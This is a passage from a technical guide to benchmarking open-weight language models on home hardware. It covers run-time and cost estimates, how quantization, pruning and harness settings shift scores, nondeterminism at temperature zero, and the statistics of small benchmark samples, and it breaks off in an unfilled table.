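The science test GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens for each, one run generates 1.98 million tokens. At 0.42 tokens a second, the run takes about 55 days. At 17.7 tokens a second it takes 31 hours, and at 64 it takes 8.6 hours.

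Machines that can hold all of GLM-5.2 in memory fall in between. A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *GLM-5.2 IQ4_XS on 4× GB10*, reports 6.28 tokens a second from four linked DGX Spark-type machines. JustVugg lists 9.0 to 9.2 for a server with six RTX 5090 cards. The cards have 192 GB in total, about half of what the experts need, so the rest must have been in the server's slower main memory. Both speeds are for one answer at a time, and batching should raise them.

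| Machine | Model | Tokens per second | 198 questions at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GB laptop, experts on the drive | GLM-5.2, 4-bit | 0.05 to 0.1 | 229 to 458 days |
| 128 GB desktop, experts on the drive | GLM-5.2, 4-bit | 0.42 | 55 days |
| The same type of desktop, after warm-up | GLM-5.2, 4-bit | 1.83 | 12.5 days |
| Four linked GB10 machines | GLM-5.2, 4-bit | 6.28 | 3.6 days |
| Six RTX 5090 cards | GLM-5.2, 4-bit | about 9.1 | 2.5 days |
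| One DGX Spark, one answer at a time | GLM-5.3-Flash, 2-bit | 17.7 | 31 hours |
| One DGX Spark, eight at a time | GLM-5.3-Flash, 2-bit | 64 | 8.6 hours |
| Two RTX 5090 cards with MTP | Qwen3.8-27B, 4-bit | 100 to 110 | 5 to 5.5 hours |

The rows use different models, so the table shows what each machine can finish but doesn't rank the machines. A model that is quick to test may be weaker, or may have lost quality through 2-bit compression.

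The 8.6-hour estimate is optimistic. Morishige measured speed with outputs of only 256 tokens, and longer texts decode more slowly. The 65,536-token context, divided among eight answers, also allows 8,192 tokens each, fewer than the 10,000 in the example. A researcher would have to enlarge the context, using some of the remaining 11 GiB of memory, or run fewer answers at once. Answers also finish at different times, so a few long ones may be running almost alone towards the end.

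The number of tokens per answer is the least certain part of the estimate. Willison notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, found that GLM-5.2 used about 43,000 output tokens per task on its index. If each answer were that long, 198 questions would take over five days at 17.7 tokens a second and almost eight months at 0.42.

Many models let the user choose how much they reason, and this setting can affect run time more than the hardware does. Morishige gave GLM-5.3-Flash ten short tasks in Japanese. The model finished in 98 seconds at the lowest of its three effort levels and in 29 minutes at the highest, which is the default. It passed seven of the nine machine-graded tasks at the lowest level and six at the highest. Nine tasks are far too few to show that extra reasoning made it worse, and it did better at high effort in separate checks of skills that agents need.

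At the highest effort, the model also spent its whole allowance of 16,384 tokens on reasoning in one task and returned an empty answer, which a harness would mark as wrong. Z.ai allowed 163,840 tokens per answer in its own reasoning tests of GLM-5.2, according to SemiAnalysis. At 17.7 tokens a second, an answer of that length takes more than two and a half hours. A home researcher who sets a lower limit to save time is testing the model under harder conditions than its developer did, and should at least report how many answers hit the limit.

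### Buying, powering and renting

Shared-memory machines became much more expensive in autumn 2026. These are US prices:

| Machine | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | $3,999 | launch, autumn 2025 |
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | $4,699 | February 2026 |
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | $6,950 | October 2026 |
| GB10 machine, 64 GB | from $4,999 | October 2026 |
| Mini PC with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, 128 GB | $3,650 | October 2026 |
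| Dell GB10 machine, 128 GB, 4 TB drive | about $10,000 | by November 2026 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra, 256 GB | about $12,300 | by November 2026 |

The Spark's price history comes from ASCII.jp's *NVIDIA、64GB版「DGX Spark」約79万円から 128GB版の発売時より高価格に* (2026). NVIDIA's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) attributes the February rise to a worldwide memory shortage. The mini PC's price comes from Funk's *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported the last two prices for the machines it tested. In Spain, Xataka tested a 256 GB Mac Studio that cost 16,329 euros with an 8 TB drive.

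The 64 GB machine has the same bandwidth as the 128 GB Spark and runs Qwen3.8-27B just as well, but it cannot hold even the 1-bit version of GLM-5.3-Flash, which takes 93 GB. Someone who wants to test only models of up to about 30 billion parameters gains little from the extra memory.

Electricity costs little by comparison. The DGX Spark has a 240-watt power supply, so a 31-hour run uses at most about 7.5 kWh. That much electricity costs 90 cents in the United States or $2 in the European Union, at the business rates of $0.12 and about $0.27 per kWh used in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026). Households may pay more. Generating eight answers at a time would cut the cost to between 25 and 56 cents.

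Knoop and Holtmann put electricity at $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens, and the hardware at another $0.01 to $0.05 over two years. They tested smaller models, of 8 to 27 billion parameters, on gaming cards that served many requests at once, and they counted the power drawn by the cards but not by the rest of the computer. They claim the hardware pays for itself within four months, assuming 30 million tokens a day, or about fifteen runs of the 198-question test.

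A $6,950 Spark that decoded 64 tokens a second without a break for two years would cost about $1.70 per million tokens in hardware, but few home researchers test that much. If its owner used it only to run the 198-question test once a week over the same two years, the hardware would cost $67 per run. Buying one makes financial sense mainly for people who test heavily or have other uses for the machine.

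Renting avoids the purchase price, but its cost is harder to compare reliably. In the discussion under vforno's post, one commenter put an Amazon server with 768 GB of memory at $12 an hour, and another quoted €2,300 a month for a server from the German company Hetzner with the same amount of memory and a professional graphics card. If the first figure is right, the price of a Spark would pay for about 24 days of continuous rental. These are forum claims from summer 2026 and may already be out of date. The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026) reports that many of Nvidia's AI servers will cost over 15% more from early 2027, which could also raise rental prices.

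Researchers can rent gaming cards too. Knoop and Holtmann ran all their experiments on cards rented through VAST.ai, a marketplace where owners rent out their machines. Someone thinking of buying an RTX 5090 could rent one for a few hours and test it with the intended model, engine and context length to see whether it runs closer to 20 tokens a second or 60.

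## Controlled comparisons: what compression and serving software do to a score

Compressing the model harder or skipping some of its experts is often the quickest way to finish a test at home, but either may change the answers. To measure the effect, a researcher needs a controlled comparison, in which they ask the same questions of two versions of a model that differ in only one respect, such as the bits per weight or the inference engine.

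### Rounding weights and removing experts

Quantization formats round weights in small groups, each with its own step size. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, gives the general formula:

stored code = round(weight ÷ step) + offset, limited to the codes available

weight used = step × (stored code − offset)

The oldest 4-bit format in llama.cpp, Q4_0, works on groups of 32 weights and has no offset, so its 16 codes must cover positive and negative values about equally. If every weight in a group lies between 0.10 and 0.40, more than half the codes are unused and the steps are about 0.05 wide. Q4_1 also stores the group's smallest value, so its 16 codes cover only the range from 0.10 to 0.40, in steps of 0.02.

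One extra bit per weight roughly halves the step, which cuts the average squared error to about a quarter. Smaller groups of weights also reduce the error, but more step sizes must be stored. A 16-bit step size shared by 32 weights adds half a bit per weight. llama.cpp's newer "K" formats arrange small groups in blocks of 256 weights and compress the step sizes too.

Some methods use sample text, called calibration data, to decide how to round. GPTQ works through the model layer by layer and chooses the rounding that keeps each layer's output closest to the original. AWQ rescales the weights so that the most influential ones lose the least precision. Two files labeled "4-bit" can therefore behave quite differently.

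Pruning removes whole experts from a mixture-of-experts model and leaves the weights of the remaining experts unchanged. The router still selects the same number of experts per token, so pruning saves memory but hardly any time. Pruning also discards anything that only the deleted experts had learned, whereas quantization makes a small error in almost every weight it touches.

### Measuring fidelity

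Most comparisons report the change in accuracy. That figure can hide a lot, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Take a test of 100 questions:

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 70 | 10 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 10 |

The original and compressed models both score 80, but 20 answers have flipped between right and wrong. Someone who wants only the total can ignore the flips, but they matter for studying which questions the model fails, because half of the compressed model's 20 failures are on questions that the original answered correctly.

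When the software picks tokens at random, two runs of the same file differ on some questions, so a careful researcher runs the original twice and counts those flips as a baseline. If its two runs differ on 18 questions, 20 flips after compression are little evidence of damage.

A finer measure, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token. It sums *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over all those tokens, where *p* is the original's probability for a token and *q* is the compressed model's. If the original gives the answers A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%, and the compressed model gives them 45%, 50% and 5%, the preferred answer changes but the divergence is only 0.005. If the probabilities on another question go from 90%, 5% and 5% to 80%, 15% and 5%, the preferred answer is still A but the divergence is 0.05. A low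 average divergence therefore does not rule out flips on questions where the original was nearly undecided.

Measuring divergence takes little text, because every token supplies a measurement, but somebody has to run the original model to get its probabilities. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next token, and lower is better. Calculating it requires only the compressed model and a sample of ordinary text. Hobbyists often choose between compressed files on perplexity alone.

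### Thirteen versions of one small model

Kurt compared versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 13 llama.cpp formats with the 16-bit original. He made every file from that original with the same tool and ran them all through the same test harness. The five tests included GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

| Format | Size reduction | GSM8K | MMLU | Average of five tests | Perplexity |
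|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | none | 77.63 | 63.50 | 69.47 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 47% | 77.48 | 63.43 | 69.41 | 7.33 |
| Q5_0 (5-bit) | 65% | 79.08 | 63.18 | 69.92 | 7.43 |
| Q5_K_S (5-bit) | 65% | 75.66 | 63.36 | 69.02 | 7.43 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 69% | 77.41 | 62.43 | 69.15 | 7.56 |
| Q3_K_L (3-bit) | 73% | 74.07 | 62.31 | 68.78 | 7.81 |
| Q3_K_S (3-bit) | 77% | 68.31 | 59.31 | 65.49 | 8.96 |

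Compression down to 4 bits barely changes the average scores. One 5-bit file scores higher than the original, which Kurt treats as possible noise. At 3 bits, the choice of format matters a lot. The smallest file loses more than nine points on GSM8K, while a slightly larger 3-bit file loses fewer than four.

The two 5-bit files in the table have the same perplexity but differ by 3.4 points on GSM8K. Some of that gap may be chance too, but a researcher could not have used perplexity to predict which file would do better on mathematics.

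This is good evidence about small models that answer briefly, but weaker evidence about the models a home researcher would want to test in 2026, which are mostly larger and reason for thousands of tokens before they answer. In a long chain of reasoning, a small error has many more chances to lead to a wrong answer.

### Longer reasoning, or shorter

*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models of 4 to 30 billion parameters at 16, 4 and 3 bits. It used up to 100 questions from each of nine benchmarks and compared several rounding methods.

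The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model kept its accuracy at 4 bits. Its average on six reasoning benchmarks was between 74.1 and 77.3, depending on the method, compared with 74.8 for the original. The 4-billion-parameter model lost accuracy more easily. On AIME25, a mathematics competition, it scored 76.7 at 16 bits, 80.0 after 4-bit AWQ and 50.0 after plain rounding to the nearest step. AIME25 scores are noisy because the test has only 30 questions, but plain rounding also cut the model's score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, from 92 to 65.

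Lian and colleagues also counted reasoning tokens. They define inflation as the percentage increase in average reasoning length over the original:

inflation = (compressed length − original length) ÷ original length × 100%

Averaged over the six reasoning benchmarks, inflation at 4 bits ranged from 3.7% to 14.4% with the better methods and was about 43% with plain rounding. At 3 bits it ranged from 19% to 292%. The longer texts contained more steps and more repetition, such as rechecking earlier results. In one test, the 4-bit version of the smaller model took 292 seconds, compared with 285 for the 16-bit version, even though the 4-bit version can produce tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

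For a home researcher, 43% more tokens would turn a 31-hour run into a 44-hour one. Longer reasoning can also lower the score, because more answers reach the output limit before they are complete.

An earlier study, *EdgeReasoning* (Kubwimana and Huang, 2025), found the opposite. It tested three small models trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, and found that 4-bit AWQ versions generated less text than the originals. This headline result comes from MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions. The pattern does not hold in the appendix's figures for MMLU itself.

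| Model | Test | Tokens per question, 16-bit | Tokens per question, 4-bit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | MMLU-Redux | 740 | 699 | −6% |
| 1.5B | MMLU | 1,142 | 984 | −14% |
| 8B | MMLU-Redux | 811 | 549 | −32% |
| 8B | MMLU | 346 | 455 | +32% |
| 14B | MMLU-Redux | 1,318 | 1,236 | −6% |
| 14B | MMLU | 1,145 | 1,148 | 0% |

The 8-billion-parameter model wrote a third less on one test and a third more on the other. The questions are unlikely to explain this, because one test's questions are drawn from the other's. The uncompressed model also averaged 811 tokens on one test and 346 on the other, which suggests that the prompts or output limits differed between the two runs.

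The kind of task probably explains some of the disagreement between the studies. Much of the inflation Lian and colleagues found was in programming and multi-step problems. Their 4-bit results on more exam-like questions were also mixed. With AWQ, the smaller Qwen3 model wrote 7% less on GPQA Diamond and 3% less on GSM8K.

A model damaged by compression may also stop too early. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 61.7 to 57.9 on MMLU-Redux, where its answers became shorter, but stayed at about 60.4 on MMLU, where they became longer. Results from one model on two tests are not conclusive, but they show that shorter output doesn't prove compression did no harm.

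There is strong evidence that compression to 3 bits makes a model's reasoning longer, at least for small models. At 4 bits, the effect depends on the rounding method and the test, so anyone who publishes a score from a compressed reasoning model should also publish its average output length.

In one experiment by Lian and colleagues, calibration data had an even larger effect than the choice of method. They compressed the 4-billion-parameter model to 3 bits with GPTQ twice, once with Wikipedia text as the calibration data and once with mathematical reasoning the model had written. The change from Wikipedia text to the model's own reasoning raised average accuracy from 28% to 65% and cut the average length of its reasoning from about 30,000 tokens to 12,000. People who download a ready-made file rarely choose its calibration data, and many never check what it was.

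### GLM-5.2 at 4 bits

Controlled comparisons of frontier-class open-weight models are rare because the uncompressed version needs so much memory. At 16 bits GLM-5.2 takes 1,507 GB. The maker of a 410 GB version in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, did test both. The model card, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, describes the same hardware, engine and harness for the two versions. The last column converts the published percentages into questions:

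| Test | Questions | 16-bit | 4-bit | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 69.70 | 69.70 | 0 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 86.60 | 86.80 | +1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 700 | 82.43 | 81.14 | −9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 95.73 | 94.51 | −2 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.92 | 92.72 | −29 |

Only the loss on GSM8K is hard to dismiss as chance. GSM8K is one of the easiest tests, so it is an odd place for the largest loss, but it also has by far the most questions, which makes small losses easier to detect. The card lists only total scores, not how many answers changed between right and wrong, so the identical GPQA Diamond scores show that both versions answered 138 questions correctly, though perhaps not the same 138.

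This version is also compressed less aggressively than "4-bit" suggests. It rounds only the experts, in groups of 16, and keeps the attention layers and the router at 16 bits. The result supports the claim that careful 4-bit compression lowers GLM-5.2's scores on ordinary tests by about a point, but it doesn't show that the loss is as small for a home file that rounds everything else as well.

### Smaller still: 2 bits and missing experts

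A 410 GB file is too large for a 128 GB desktop. TurinTech's *GLM-5.2-MaxMin108-GGUF* fits on one DGX Spark because it is a 2-bit version of the model with only 108 of the 256 experts in each layer.

TurinTech first ran 1.93 million tokens of English text from ten fields through the 2-bit model. It scored each expert by multiplying the weight the router gave it by the size of its output, then chose the 108 experts that best protected the worst-served field. With a set chosen from code alone, the model produced repetitive text on three of five prompts from other subjects, but with the final set it did so on none.

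The pruned model still scored much lower on all 14,042 MMLU questions, at 63.00 against 87.29 for the 2-bit model before pruning. On MBPP it solved 62.6% of problems, down from 71.0%. A rival version with half the experts lost about as much on MMLU but almost nothing on MBPP. Pruning evidently damages knowledge more than it damages the ability to write short programs. TurinTech warns that the pruned model can make factual errors in fluent, confident prose, and that a 120-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would probably score higher.

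(TurinTech also claims that perplexity points the other way, with code suffering more than general text. Its own table shows the reverse. After pruning, perplexity rose by 30% on code and by 65% on general text, which agrees with the task scores.)

The 24-point loss measures pruning alone. The 87.29 baseline is the score of a file already compressed to 2 bits, not of the released model. TurinTech did not test the 16-bit model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much accuracy was lost in going from 16 bits to 2.

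For 2-bit files without pruning, much of the public evidence consists of user reports. On the discussion page for Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF*, a popular collection of compressed files, one user describes running GSM8K on three of them. Two 4-bit files finished and scored 95%, but a 2-bit file looped endlessly at question 37 of 1,319 in all five runs. Other users report similar trouble with another 2-bit file and a 3-bit one. A different 2-bit file from the same collection reportedly does not loop, and TurinTech completed all of MMLU with what appears to be that file.

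These reports show that a 2-bit file can fail in ways an average score would not reveal, but they don't establish that the lost bits caused the failure. The first user ran questions 36, 37 and 38 separately without trouble, so a software fault that carried something over from earlier questions, such as text in the engine's cache, may have contributed.

### One model, scores of 91.2 and 69.7

Serving software and harness settings can change a score by more than compression does. Z.ai's model card, *GLM 5.2 FP8*, reports a GPQA Diamond score of 91.2 for GLM-5.2. The same model scored 69.7 at full precision in the harness used for the comparison on FriendliAI's site. Compression cannot explain the 21.5-point gap, because the lower score came from the full-precision model.

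One likely cause is the output limit, which was 163,840 tokens in Z.ai's tests. The other harness, the widely used lm-evaluation-harness, stops after 256 tokens by default. The maker of the 4-bit version raised that limit after noticing that it cut off the model's reasoning and ruined its scores. But the sample command for serving that version sets a context of 32,768 tokens, a fifth of Z.ai's limit. If the tests ran with the same setting, the longest answers would still have been cut short.

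The harness also has to find the answer in the model's text. If it is set up to read a letter in brackets and the model writes a sentence, a correct answer can count as wrong. Lian and colleagues found that Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, scored zero on a programming test because its output format did not match the one the harness was set up to read. For some of its mathematics tests, Z.ai told the model exactly how to format its answer and used another model, GPT-5.5, to judge the results.

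The prompt template, the pattern of markers and standing instructions that the software wraps around each question, can cause trouble earlier in the process. Each model is trained to work with a particular template. GLM-5.2's template sets reasoning effort to high by default. With a short output limit, the model can then run out of tokens before it answers, as GLM-5.3-Flash did on the DGX Spark, so TurinTech recommends turning reasoning off for its version. Developers' scores for such models usually come from runs with reasoning on.

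Compression and serving software can also interact. TurinTech tried twice to run IFEval, a test of following instructions, and gave up both times. llama.cpp returned an error whenever the model's output broke the format declared by the template. This happened on roughly 1% to 4% of prompts with the pruned models and never with the model before pruning. A test harness would show a drop in the ability to follow instructions if it counted these errors as wrong answers, but no drop if it left those prompts out.

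A score of 69.7 is therefore useless as an estimate of what GLM-5.2 can do on GPQA Diamond. Comparing 69.7 at 16 bits with 69.7 at 4 bits can still be informative, because the same harness lowered both scores. This helps home researchers, since few can reproduce a developer's settings but most can hold their own constant.

This reasoning has limits. If the harness cut off the answers that needed the longest reasoning, both versions failed those questions, and the comparison misses any damage compression did there. Lian and colleagues found that compression did the most harm on such long, difficult problems. A faulty harness can also reverse a comparison. In their tests, Phi-4 scored 55 on GPQA Diamond at 16 bits and between 61 and 69 at 4 bits. Compression is very unlikely to have improved the model by up to 14 points. Phi-4 also scored only 44 on GSM8K, where the much smaller Qwen3 model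 scored 94, so the format problem probably affected more tests than the one where Lian and colleagues acknowledge it.

A small difference between two compressed versions of a model is worth interpreting only after the researcher has roughly reproduced the published score of the uncompressed model, or of a smaller one from the same family.

### Why temperature zero does not fix the answer

Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The same prompt should then give the same answer every time, but in practice it often does not.

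Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model does billions of additions per token, and fast software chooses their order partly by how many requests it is processing together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this gives the same prompt slightly different probabilities when it is run alone and when it is run in a batch. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token then follows from a different text.

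Hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero mainly because batch sizes change, according to an analysis by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025). Batch size depends on how many other customers are using the model at that moment, which no user can control. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a summary of that work by the software vendor Morph, reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs. All 1,000 outputs matched once the software added numbers in the same order for every batch size.

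That remedy slows inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the SGLang engine ran 34% slower on average in its deterministic mode, and that Thinking Machines Lab had measured a 61.5% slowdown with its own version.

Running one answer at a time at home keeps the batch size constant, which avoids the main cause of variation in hosted models. Running several answers in a batch brings this variation back, because the batch can shrink as answers finish.

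Hardware can affect scores too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that accuracy and output length varied between them. Two researchers running the same model file on the same questions can therefore get different scores on different GPUs. Number format also causes variation. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers a correction that brings the outputs of different precisions closer together but does not guarantee that they match.

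This weakens many comparisons that rely on temperature zero. Lian and colleagues chose that setting to remove random variation, but it removes only the deliberate randomness, and some of the flips in such a study may come from the order in which numbers are added. The baseline described earlier, a second run of the original, solves this problem.

Temperature zero may also be the wrong setting. Z.ai tested GLM-5.2 at a temperature of 1.0, and TurinTech found that its pruned model wrote noticeably better text with some randomness than without. Copying the developer's settings and averaging several runs usually gives a better estimate of a model's ability. Temperature zero is more useful for tracking down a software fault, where the researcher wants as little variation as possible.

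### Differences between hosts

Everything above also applies to a company that hosts an open-weight model. It chooses an engine, a precision, a template and an output limit, and its customers may not see any of these choices. A host that copied the sample command for the 4-bit GLM-5.2 would offer a 32,768-token context, and its customers could not reproduce Z.ai's reasoning scores, no matter how good the weights were.

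Developers have reason to catch such faults, because users blame the model. A vendor-verification test runs the same prompts with the same sampling settings on the developer's own service and on each host, then compares the results. Moonshot AI's K2 Vendor Verifier, published in 2025, checks how closely the tool calls from a host's copy of Kimi K2 match those from Moonshot's own service. Tool calls suit this purpose because software can check their format and one misplaced character can make a call fail.

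An outsider can build a small version of this test for any model with an official API. The test should send the same prompts to the official service twice to measure how much its answers vary. Another host or a home computer passes if its answers differ from the official ones by no more than that amount. The official service is an imperfect reference, however, because it may itself run a compressed version of the model or change without notice.

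### When a home score applies to the released model

A score measured at home applies to the compressed model running on that particular software, and it can't be taken as the released model's score until someone has checked it against a full-precision reference.

A researcher can do the check at home for a model of moderate size. The 16-bit Qwen3.8-27B fits on a DGX Spark, where memory bandwidth limits it to about 5 tokens a second. Answering 198 questions at 10,000 tokens each would therefore take at least four and a half days one at a time, or perhaps less than a day in batches of eight. The researcher needs to do this only once for each compressed file and test.

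The 16-bit version of GLM-5.2 would fill the memory of almost three of the largest Mac Studios, so its reference run needs a rented evaluation rig or the developer's API. A sample of the questions is enough to find a large fault, but not a difference of one or two points. The researcher can then run the remaining questions at home and report the measured difference alongside the score.

To separate the possible causes of a discrepancy, a researcher can run two precisions in the same engine, which isolates the effect of compression, and run the same compressed weights in two engines, which isolates the effect of the software. If a compressed model scores ten points too low at home and a second engine gives the same result, the compression or the shared settings are more likely causes than the engine.

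Few home files come with either check. *GLM-5.3 for colibrì (int4-gs64)*, a 4-bit conversion for the engine that streams experts from a drive, is unusual in disclosing this. Its maker confirms that the model writes coherent text and that two ways of fetching the experts give identical output, but has not compared its tokens with those of the reference software. The engine also labels the model GLM-5.2, because the two releases have nearly identical configuration files. A researcher who copied the name from the engine's log would publish the score under the wrong model, so the record should include a checksum of the model files.

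## Question-and-answer benchmarks and the statistics of small samples

A question-and-answer benchmark is a list of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. These are the easiest tests to run at home because they need no tools or scaffold. But a slow machine limits how many questions a researcher can ask, and on a short test two equally good models can differ by several points by chance. Readers need statistics to judge whether a gap is real, but *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any.

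### Two ways to score an answer

A harness can score a multiple-choice question from the model's token probabilities, without generating any text. It feeds in the question and the options, ends the prompt with "Answer:" and reads the probability that the model assigns to each of the tokens A, B, C and D. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer. If the options are phrases, the harness can append each one in turn and multiply the probabilities of its tokens. Every extra token lowers the product, which favors short options, so some harnesses adjust for length.

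This method suits slow machines because it needs almost no decoding. The harness supplies every token in advance, so nearly all the work is prefill. On the desktop that ran GLM-5.2 from a drive at 0.42 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take 6.6 hours per question, whereas reading every expert from that drive once takes about two minutes.

Answer probabilities also remove the noise that comes from randomly sampling answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A model that assigns the right letter a probability of 70% scores 0.7, its average score over many sampled answers. In Miller's example, where these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this cuts the variance of the total score by two-thirds compared with grading one sampled answer per question.

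Scoring by answer probabilities makes a reasoning model answer before it has reasoned, so its score on a hard mathematics problem reflects little more than a first guess. Miller therefore limits the method to tests that do not use chain-of-thought reasoning. The method probably understates a model's ability slightly on questions that only require recalling a fact and greatly on problems with many steps, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other. Answer probabilities are a reasonable way to check whether compression has damaged a model's factual knowledge, but they cannot replace a developer's GPQA Diamond score obtained with long reasoning.

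Researchers can instead let the model write a full response, then grade it against an answer key or have a second model judge it. The judge can also make errors. Arawjo's simulations show that researchers who run significance tests directly on judges' scores too often find differences that do not exist. For ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, the risk was greatest when a standard measure of agreement between judge and humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, which most people would consider excellent.

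A researcher can correct the judge's bias by grading a random sample of the answers by hand. If the judge gives 1,000 answers an average of 82%, but its scores average 4 points too high on the 100 graded by hand, the corrected estimate is 78%. Prediction-powered inference, the method Arawjo recommends, builds on this correction and includes the uncertainty of the hand-graded sample in the error bars. Grading the sample takes some hours of reading but no computing.

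### Error bars for a single score

The usual approach treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to another:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a benchmark score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the proportion of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. At 85% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is 2.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 80% to 90%. At 85% on all 14,042 MMLU questions, the standard error is 0.3 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

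Someone checking a developer's published score on the same 198 questions should expect a smaller discrepancy than this, because only the randomness of the answers contributes to it.

Asking each question several times reduces that randomness. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Using the same number of tokens to ask four times as many questions once each would cut it by three-quarters. Repeats are therefore mainly useful when no more questions are available. On a test with 198 questions, Miller calculates that collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. The ten answers to each question must first be averaged into one score, because counting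 all 1,980 answers as independent results would make the error bars far too narrow.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness instead of sampling each question repeatedly. On a true/false test with evenly spread difficulty, the model at temperature zero gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of one sampled answer per question at normal temperature, so the noise is no lower, and the researcher can no longer reduce it by repeating questions. The setting can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% in Miller's second example.

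### Questions that share a source

The usual standard error formula assumes that the questions are independent. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or translating one problem into several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage, for example, may get every question about it wrong. Clustered standard errors account for this by adding a term for the correlation between results within each group. Miller found that they were 3.05 times as large as ordinary standard errors on the reading test DROP, 1.88 times as large on the multilingual mathematics test MGSM, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

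If each source supplies *m* questions and the correlation between results from the same source is ρ, a simple approximation is:

effective number of questions = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well such formulas predict real results. In one experiment, a small Qwen model answered problems from GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 from the results. The score's standard deviation was 2.65 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.24 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74, so by the formula the 100 problems gave only as much information as about 13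 independent ones.

Tasks from the same software repository are much less alike. Qiu also analysed 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, and found a typical correlation of about 0.035 within repositories. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

Clustered errors work only with a reasonable number of groups. Resampling whole templates, a related method, produced intervals that covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. Resampling repositories covered it 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier results on similar questions and widens the interval accordingly, which restored coverage to 93–98% on the concentrated mathematics sets. Anyone writing a test at home can avoid most of the problem by using many sources and writing only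 a few questions from each.

### The 200-question comparison

In *GLM 5.2 W4A16*, FriendliAI compares its 388 GB, 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 with the 8-bit reference on 200 MMLU questions. The 4-bit version scored 86.5% and the reference 80.0%. FriendliAI attributes the gap to noise and concludes that the two versions perform equally well.

Each score has its own standard error, and for independent samples the error of the difference combines them:

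4-bit version: √(0.865 × 0.135 ÷ 200) = 2.4 points

8-bit reference: √(0.800 × 0.200 ÷ 200) = 2.8 points

difference: √(2.4² + 2.8²) = 3.7 points

The difference of 6.5 points therefore has a 95% interval from −0.8 to 13.8. That interval includes both zero and a gain of 13 points, so the result shows neither that the 4-bit version is better nor that the two versions are at parity. To support a claim of parity, a researcher would have to choose a margin beforehand, such as 2 points either way, and show that the whole interval lies within it.

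The reference score looks suspiciously low, so the interval, which nearly rules out any loss from compression, probably makes compression look better than it is. Rounding the weights is very unlikely to have improved the model by 6.5 points. TurinTech's 2-bit version of the same model scored 87.3% on the full MMLU, and a model at that level would score 80% or less on 200 random questions less than 1% of the time. The harnesses differ, so this comparison doesn't prove that the reference run was faulty, but a fault would explain the gap better than a benefit from compression.

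If both versions answered the same 200 questions, a paired comparison would be more informative. It uses only the questions on which exactly one version was right. If *b* questions favour the first version and *c* favour the second:

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The 4-bit version had 173 correct answers and the reference 160, so *b* − *c* is 13. Many combinations fit those totals:

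| Only the 4-bit version right | Only the 8-bit version right | Standard error | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
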